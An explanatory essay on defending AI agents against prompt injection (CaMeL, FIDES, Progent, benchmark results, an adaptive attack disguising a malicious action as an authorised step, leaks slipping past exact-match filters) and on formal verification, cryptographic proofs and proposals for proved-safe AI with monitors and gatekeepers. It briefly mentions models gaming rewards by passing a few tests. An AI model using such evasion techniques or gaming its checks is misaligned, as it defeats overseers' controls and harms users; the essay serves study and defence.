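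The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that when the model follows an injection does not depend on secrets. It covers only leaks to an attacker who sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. It does not cover an injection that deletes the user's files without revealing anything. Dongol notes that a system that blocks every call is trivially secure by this definition, so developers have to measure usefulness separately.

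CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built on CaMeL, checks the plan before the agent acts. It can enforce rules about the order of actions, such as requiring approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If a plan could break a rule, a model checker returns a sequence of steps that breaks it, and the planning model tries to repair the plan. CaMeL's own checks still run afterwards, because some rules depend on values not known in advance.

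### The cost in completed tasks

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. The drop in completion rate can be much larger on some kinds of task. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, it completed about 70% without its policy checks and 37.5% with them. There are only 16 banking tasks, so the margin of error is about 27 percentage points either way.

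Costa and colleagues measured the same trade-off for FIDES. All of these results use GPT-4o and involve no attack:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Share of tasks in which data must determine the actions | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

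Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent. None succeeded against either agent when the checks were on, after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. The security in this test therefore came from the policy checks. FIDES mainly makes the agent more useful, by hiding untrusted text from the planning model so that the model's later actions still count as trusted. Some of the remaining loss in usefulness occurred because GPT-4o handled the hidden values badly. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1.

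Garby and colleagues' agent lost less performance on the banking tasks. It completed 75% of them with GPT-5.2, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. The task required the agent to endorse the file's contents, and it did. When two of the models were tested without `endorse`, no attack succeeded, but one model's completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5%.

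Only 47 of the 144 combinations of task and attack behind these figures really test the tracking. In the other 97, the attack needed an action that an ordinary plan for the task would never include, and fixing the plan in advance is normally enough to stop such attacks.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent does nothing. Ma and colleagues cite results from *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, on which no attack succeeded against CaMeL with any model, but CaMeL also completed none of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes one practical difficulty in new settings. The planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so someone must first document every tool's output format.

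### Progent and a handmade attack

Progent puts a list of permitted tool calls between an ordinary agent and its tools. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the first list from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. For example, a list might allow Slack messages to Alice and nobody else. If A(P) is the set of calls that list P allows, a new list P′ takes effect automatically only if

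$$A(P')\subseteq A(P).$$

A solver, which is ordinary software, checks this condition, and any list that would allow a new call needs approval. The proof guarantees that the agent's permissions can never grow without approval, but not that the first list is safe or that whoever approves the changes makes good decisions.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion in this test to represent a careless user, so the guarantee did not limit expansions, and the 1.0% is an empirical result. When a person reviewed the first list and each expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed approval.

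The language model that proposes new lists is an obvious target, because it reads untrusted text. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tried to exploit it by disguising the malicious action as a routine step that the user had already authorised. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, three times on eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites:

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
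|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, but an attacker who knows about Progent can use either. Choosing the better attack for each suite gives an average of 4.8%, so the adaptive attack's 2.6% understates what an informed attacker can do. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the polite disguise made the agent less likely to obey. If so, the 2.6% partly reflects a badly written attack.

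They also tried only one handwritten template. They did not use a program to search for better wording or try attacks that use only permitted calls, which Progent cannot block. The defences broken in *The Attacker Moves Second* had also looked strong against weaker attacks. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools of this type, acknowledge most of these limits. The added security also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

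*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the tester inserts the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's actions, as if the model had been completely taken over, and checks whether the surrounding software blocks it. The test suits any defence meant to work without relying on the model, because a model that happens to ignore the injection cannot improve the result. It covers only the calls that the tester inserts.

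### Zero leaks in 15,000 attacks

Checks in ordinary code can also protect a chatbot. The April 2026 study *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested a filter that blocked any answer containing parts of the chatbot's instructions. The filter let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The strongest defence that relied on the model leaked nearly everything after 277 rounds of ten prompts each.

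The rule of three would put this attacker's success rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence if its 15,000 attempts were independent. The attacker kept rewriting its best prompts, so the attempts were not independent and may provide much less evidence than 15,000 separate ideas would. The total is also unclear, because the paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000.

The way the experiment counted leaks is a bigger problem. The filter and the scoring program both searched for exact pieces of text. If the chatbot had spelled out a secret letter by letter or written it in a simple code, the filter would have let the answer through and the scoring program would have recorded no leak. A result of zero was therefore almost guaranteed. However, if the filter's code is correct, no answer that passes contains a secret word for word, and this can be established without testing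 any attacks.

### When the model need not be trusted

A developer can rely on these designs without trusting the model to resist injection if three conditions hold: the agent can settle its plan before it reads anything untrusted, the labels and policies are correct, and false data in a permitted action would do no serious harm. The summary for the manager meets these conditions if the manager knows it could be wrong. Labels are easy to get wrong. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, that text is treated as trusted, and Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES also treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

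The designs rule out tasks in which untrusted text has to determine the action. For example, an agent cannot safely carry out every item on a to-do list that strangers can add to, or pay a bill according to instructions in a file that an attacker might have replaced. Dongol's theorem also does not apply to agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, because they have no fixed plan to compare with.

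Costa and colleagues propose a compromise for some of these tasks. If the user wants the agent to add meetings from emails to a calendar, the quarantined model can answer only yes or no when asked whether an email contains a meeting request. The planning model uses this answer to decide whether to create an event, and the quarantined model fills in the details. An attacker can still create a false event, but cannot make the agent do anything else. If there are eight possible actions, the attacker controls at most three bits of information. This is safe only if none of the possible actions would do serious harm if an attacker chose it.

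The other option is to ask the user, and the protection then depends on exactly what the user approves. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply to an email, and the software then lets the agent send one message. If the model follows an injected instruction first, the agent uses that message to send her private data to the attacker, and the software blocks her real reply. If she instead approves the exact contents of the reply, the software blocks the injected message unless it is identical to the approved reply.

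## Verified software and proposals to prove AI systems safe

The ordinary software that blocks an AI agent's forbidden tool calls can contain mistakes, and so can the operating system, compiler and processor it depends on. Programmers have used formal verification to prove such components correct for decades, and attackers have had years to try to break the verified components.

### How proved software has failed

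seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. In 2013 Murray and colleagues proved that it enforces a policy on information flow, so that one program cannot read or change another's data unless the policy allows it. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, describes this proof as a milestone. The kernel has 8,700 lines of code and took 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for every line of code.

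Four years later, researchers found Spectre, a flaw in the processors that such kernels run on. To save time, a processor predicts which branch a program will take and starts running it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work still affects how long later operations take. An attacker can measure those times to work out secret data. The proof did not cover timing, so it remained correct even though secrets could leak this way.

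Böhme classes this as a missing security property, because nobody had required that running times be independent of secrets. It is also a fault in the model of the machine, since the property cannot be stated in a model that leaves out timing. The guarantee is hard to repair. A rule against running secret-dependent branches early would stop Spectre, but the related flaw Meltdown needs a different rule about the processor's cache. Future processors may need more rules.

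Compilers have a similar problem. Suppose a program overwrites a password in memory just before it finishes. A compiler may delete that step to save time, because nothing reads the overwritten memory afterwards. The program's output is the same, so the compiler's correctness proof still holds, but the password stays in memory for an attacker to find.

Other proofs modeled the machine well enough but used the wrong specification, the precise statement to be proved. One proof showed that Nakamoto's consensus protocol, which Bitcoin's computers use to agree on a shared record, is safe and keeps making progress. However, an attacker who splits the network can still make the protocol's confirmations unreliable. Preventing this requires another property, finality, which the proof did not cover.

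An axiom can also be false. Kang and colleagues found an axiom in the correctness proof of the CompCert compiler that did not hold in practice, so a program compiled with CompCert could compute the wrong result. Bognar and colleagues examined two enclave designs that had security proofs. An enclave is a protected area that keeps a program's data safe from the rest of the device. The researchers found nine assumptions that could fail, such as that all components use the same key size, and built a successful attack from each.

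False axioms are the easiest of these faults to repair because they are written down and people can test them, whereas someone has to think of a missing property before it can be added. Even reading a specification is hard. Böhme recounts that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed a week to understand seL4's correctness proof well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

Despite these problems, verified software has still improved security. Ammann (2026) recounts in *Safeguarded AI* that components such as seL4 withstood long attempts by professional attackers to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter. Böhme ranks seL4 and CompCert among the most secure systems ever built. Spectre also affected unverified operating systems, which had many other flaws that seL4's proof rules out.

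Böhme concludes that people must assume that any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. By Herley's argument, no observation could refute that claim. More usefully, Böhme makes a practical proposal that after proving a system secure, its developers should attack the actual system, trace every successful attack to the property, assumption or model that allowed it, correct that, and prove the system secure again.

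### Cryptographic proofs and the problems they rely on

Cryptographers rarely prove that an attack is impossible. They usually prove a reduction, which shows how to turn any successful attack on a scheme into a solution of some mathematical problem. Suppose that solving the problem takes at least T steps, and that the reduction turns any method of forging signatures into a solver that takes at most c times as long. Forging a signature then takes at least

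$$t\;\ge\;\frac{T}{c}$$

steps. With T = 2¹²⁸ and c = 2⁴⁰, the proof guarantees only 2⁸⁸ steps, so a reduction that wastes a lot of time gives a much weaker guarantee than the problem's difficulty suggests.

The larger uncertainty is in T. Nobody has proved that any of the problems behind public-key cryptography is hard. Designers estimate T from the fastest known method of solving the problem, which shows only that the problem is no harder than that. A reduction therefore replaces a question about every possible attack on the scheme with a question about how hard one well-defined problem is, and the answer is empirical. The proofs about undetectable backdoors depend on assumptions whose support is also empirical.

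HAWK, a digital signature scheme, shows how such an assumption can fail. Its designers wanted it to resist attacks by quantum computers and be more efficient than the alternatives. They based it on the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to determine whether two regular grids of points in a high-dimensional space have the same shape but different orientations. NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) lists HAWK among nine schemes that advanced in May 2026 after 18 months of evaluation.

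In June, Anthropic told HAWK's designers that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing charges. One researcher who was not an expert on lattices gave occasional guidance. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry in the grid could attack the scheme. The model found such a symmetry in HAWK's grid, which the earlier work had left open as a possibility.

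Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, prove that an attacker can use the symmetry to reduce recovering a HAWK-n key to finding the shortest vectors in grids of dimension n/2 + 1. That dimension is 129 for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a challenge. The expected number of steps needed to break HAWK-256 fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack took three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores.

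The attack remains impractical against the larger keys that HAWK's designers intended for real use. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove the efficiency that made HAWK attractive, and the designers withdrew HAWK from the competition. The reduction was sound. *Summary of the HAWK attack*, which Claude wrote, explains that the attack solved the underlying problem directly and that the error was in the estimate of how hard that problem was.

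In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, recalls that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. The article gives the usual view that confidence in a scheme grows with the number of attacks it survives, but under a simple count, these near misses would count as evidence of security. Ducas also notes that a person reached similar results later that week, so finding the weakness did not require an AI.

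A separate claim about HAWK failed because the program that verifies signatures barely checks whether a key is valid. The specification claimed certain protections beyond preventing forgery, including some against attackers who register public keys of their own choosing. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refutes this claim for the scheme exactly as specified.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), expects more progress in attacking public-key schemes, because they all depend on a few conveniently structured problems that too few people have studied to be certain no good attacks remain. He is less worried about symmetric ciphers such as AES, whose designers deliberately made them hard to untangle. AES has no reduction to a famous hard problem, and people trust it because serious attacks on the full cipher have failed since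 2001.

### The dispute over provable security

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have criticised cryptographers' use of proofs since 2004. In Böhme's summary, they object that cryptographers advertise their guarantees as final. Their examples include incorrect proofs, idealised models, broken assumptions, inadequate definitions, and proofs that refer to algorithms nobody could construct.

Oded Goldreich, a theoretical computer scientist, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that their criticism rested on philosophical mistakes and misconceptions about theoretical research. Other defenders of provable security rely on Krawczyk and Shoup's point that testing cannot rule out attacks nobody has imagined.

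The two sides disagree more about how to describe a proof than about what it establishes. Koblitz and Menezes are right that "provably secure" suggests more than a reduction guarantees, and HAWK is a good example. But HAWK's proof also identified the exact problem for researchers to attack. When they succeeded, it was clear which schemes were affected. Green notes that the attack does not carry over to Falcon, a related scheme based on a different problem.

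### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from programs to the effects of AI systems on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

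A neural network verifier proves that certain inputs lead to certain outputs, so it needs no world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want to prove that a system's outputs lead to acceptable outcomes, which requires a model of the world the system acts on. For example, whether opening a valve is safe depends on the pipes, so the proof has to include a model of them.

They do not ask for a perfect model. Some uncertainty has known probabilities, as with a die. For other uncertainty, nobody can say what the probabilities are, and the verifier then has to consider a whole set W of possible models. A typical guarantee would be

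$$\max_{w\in W}\ \Pr_w[\text{harm}]\;\le\;p,$$

so that the probability of harm is at most p whichever model in W is the true one. Dalrymple and colleagues think that society should choose p by collective deliberation. They also accept weaker guarantees, such as an estimated bound that becomes more accurate with more computation.

They make the familiar argument against relying on tests, which is that attackers may find failures that testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using theory, but engineers could check their theory against thousands of real bridges, and bridges rarely face an attacker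 who searches for their weakest point.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Nora Ammann, who directs a British programme based on these ideas, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* to answer critics such as Andrew Dickson. Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers used formal methods to check the landing software of the Perseverance Mars rover, but those proofs covered the software's logic and could not rule out a short circuit.

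Dickson's main objection is that the necessary models and data are lacking. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine can never make anything harmful would require predicting what any sequence might do to a human body. But a leading simulation from 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Data on the starting conditions are also scarce. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole.

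Ammann replies that a model can be useful without being precise, as long as it errs on the safe side. For example, it need not predict a temperature exactly if it correctly puts an upper limit of 50 degrees on it. To show that a virus cannot infect people, Ammann would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair could let the virus in. This requires simulating patches of cell membrane about 200 nanometres across, not a whole body. This test would also rule out some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

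This answers the demand for whole-body simulations well, but it does not settle whether the smaller model errs on the safe side. Experiments cannot establish that a model includes every way into the cell, though they can reveal one it missed. Adding possibilities to W makes it more likely to include the true model but also raises the bound, until nothing can be approved. Interval bounds on neural networks have the same weakness. The method would also cover only infection, and a DNA sequence can do harm in other ways.

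In a comment on Ammann's essay, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, proposes that a biosafety board approve a list of safe sequences and that a "gatekeeper" stop the machine from making anything else. This avoids biological prediction altogether, since software can check exactly whether a sequence is on the list, much as it checks an agent's tool calls. The proof then guarantees that the machine follows the list, while the board still judges what is safe.

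Dickson also objected to the idea that proofs could guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that this misdescribes the proposal, which allows the specification to include a probability of harm. The 2024 paper does allow this, although some of its supporters have written elsewhere as if proofs could make disasters impossible.

Ammann adds a monitor that compares what happens with what the world model predicted, and hands control to a simpler backup system if they differ. The verifier then has to prove only that the backup could still recover the situation over the next few steps, which is much easier than proving that the AI will be safe forever. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, replies that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. But a monitor would be useful even then, because the guarantee depends on the world model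 and the monitor tests that model while the system runs, though it may detect a mistake too late.

Hatfield-Dodds is more persuasive about scope. Supporters tend to discuss well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is needed. Ammann concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for something as open as natural language. Electricity grids and supply chains are better candidates. Hatfield-Dodds called the whole proposal "vaporware". Another commenter replied that it was less than a year old and that funded projects would test it.

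### What the British programme has delivered

Those projects belong mainly to Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 and ends in 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and thereby to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

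The programme has since changed direction twice. It first cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI for writing models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general AI models were improving so quickly they would probably acquire these skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for verification. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely.

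By mid-2026 the programme had funded theory and tools and completed some preparatory work. One team, for instance, interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes. ARIA's published accounts describe no AI system operating in the physical world under a proved bound on harm. This fits the critics' expectations but does not prove them right, because ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of the mathematics.

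The programme's latest call for proposals, which closed in July 2026, resembles the cycle that Böhme recommends. It offered to fund some teams to build verified security components and others to attack those components.

### What cheaper proofs change

Formal proof used to be too laborious for most software, but AI has quickly changed this. Mathematicians had expected to spend years translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents finished the translation in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. Their proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and is 13 million lines long, 65 times the length of the seL4 proof.

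According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant for the same task, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. Nobody needs to trust the agents, because Lean checks their work. Lean (2026) lists several independent versions of the small program that does the checking, so a bug like the one in the neural network verifiers' shared library is less likely to go unnoticed.

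Fermat's Last Theorem is an ideal case, however. Its statement fits on one line, and Lean's main library already contained an agreed version, so a program could confirm that the agents had proved the intended theorem. Security claims about software are rarely so short. Green warns that a proof in Lean is only as good as the wording of its theorem, and checking that wording often takes an expert.

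The same methods now work on real programs. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe translating cryptographic code into Lean, where AI systems prove that it matches a mathematical specification. In another project, an AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original:

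$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x))=x\quad\text{for every } x \text{ within the size limit.}$$

This theorem is useful and covers more inputs than anyone could test. But it does not alone establish that the program makes files smaller or that other software can read them, because two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The AI's version also passed zlib's ordinary test suite, which is evidence about both properties.

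A programmer then ran the verified version 105 million times on automatically generated inputs, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). The runs found no memory errors in the application's own code, an impressive result for the proof, but they did find two bugs in places the proofs did not cover. One was a buffer overflow, a mistake that lets a program write outside its allotted memory. According to the programmer, it was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses.

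Making proofs easier to produce therefore removes one obstacle, the labour that limited verification to small and critical programs such as seL4. Developers could also redo a proof every time they change the code. Dalrymple expects this to help with training AI too, because a model that has to prove its code correct for all cases cannot earn its reward by passing a few tests. The model could still exploit a badly chosen theorem, as the example of the two idle functions suggests.

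Writing proofs quickly with AI does not answer most of Dickson's objections. Proving Fermat's Last Theorem required no measurements of the world, but an AI needs them to learn which proteins let a virus into a cell. It also cannot establish, just by writing proofs, that the machine in a laboratory is the one the proof describes. Ammann lists this last problem among the programme's open challenges, and expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will have to concentrate on auditing specifications and assumptions.

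Those assumptions will also face stronger attacks. The AI models that write proofs can also search for weaknesses in the mathematical problems that cryptographic proofs depend on, and a search that cost $100,000 found one in HAWK. Anyone can confirm an attack that runs by trying it on a fresh key, but attacks that exist only on paper are harder to confirm. Claude found a faster theoretical attack on a weakened version of AES within a week, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct.
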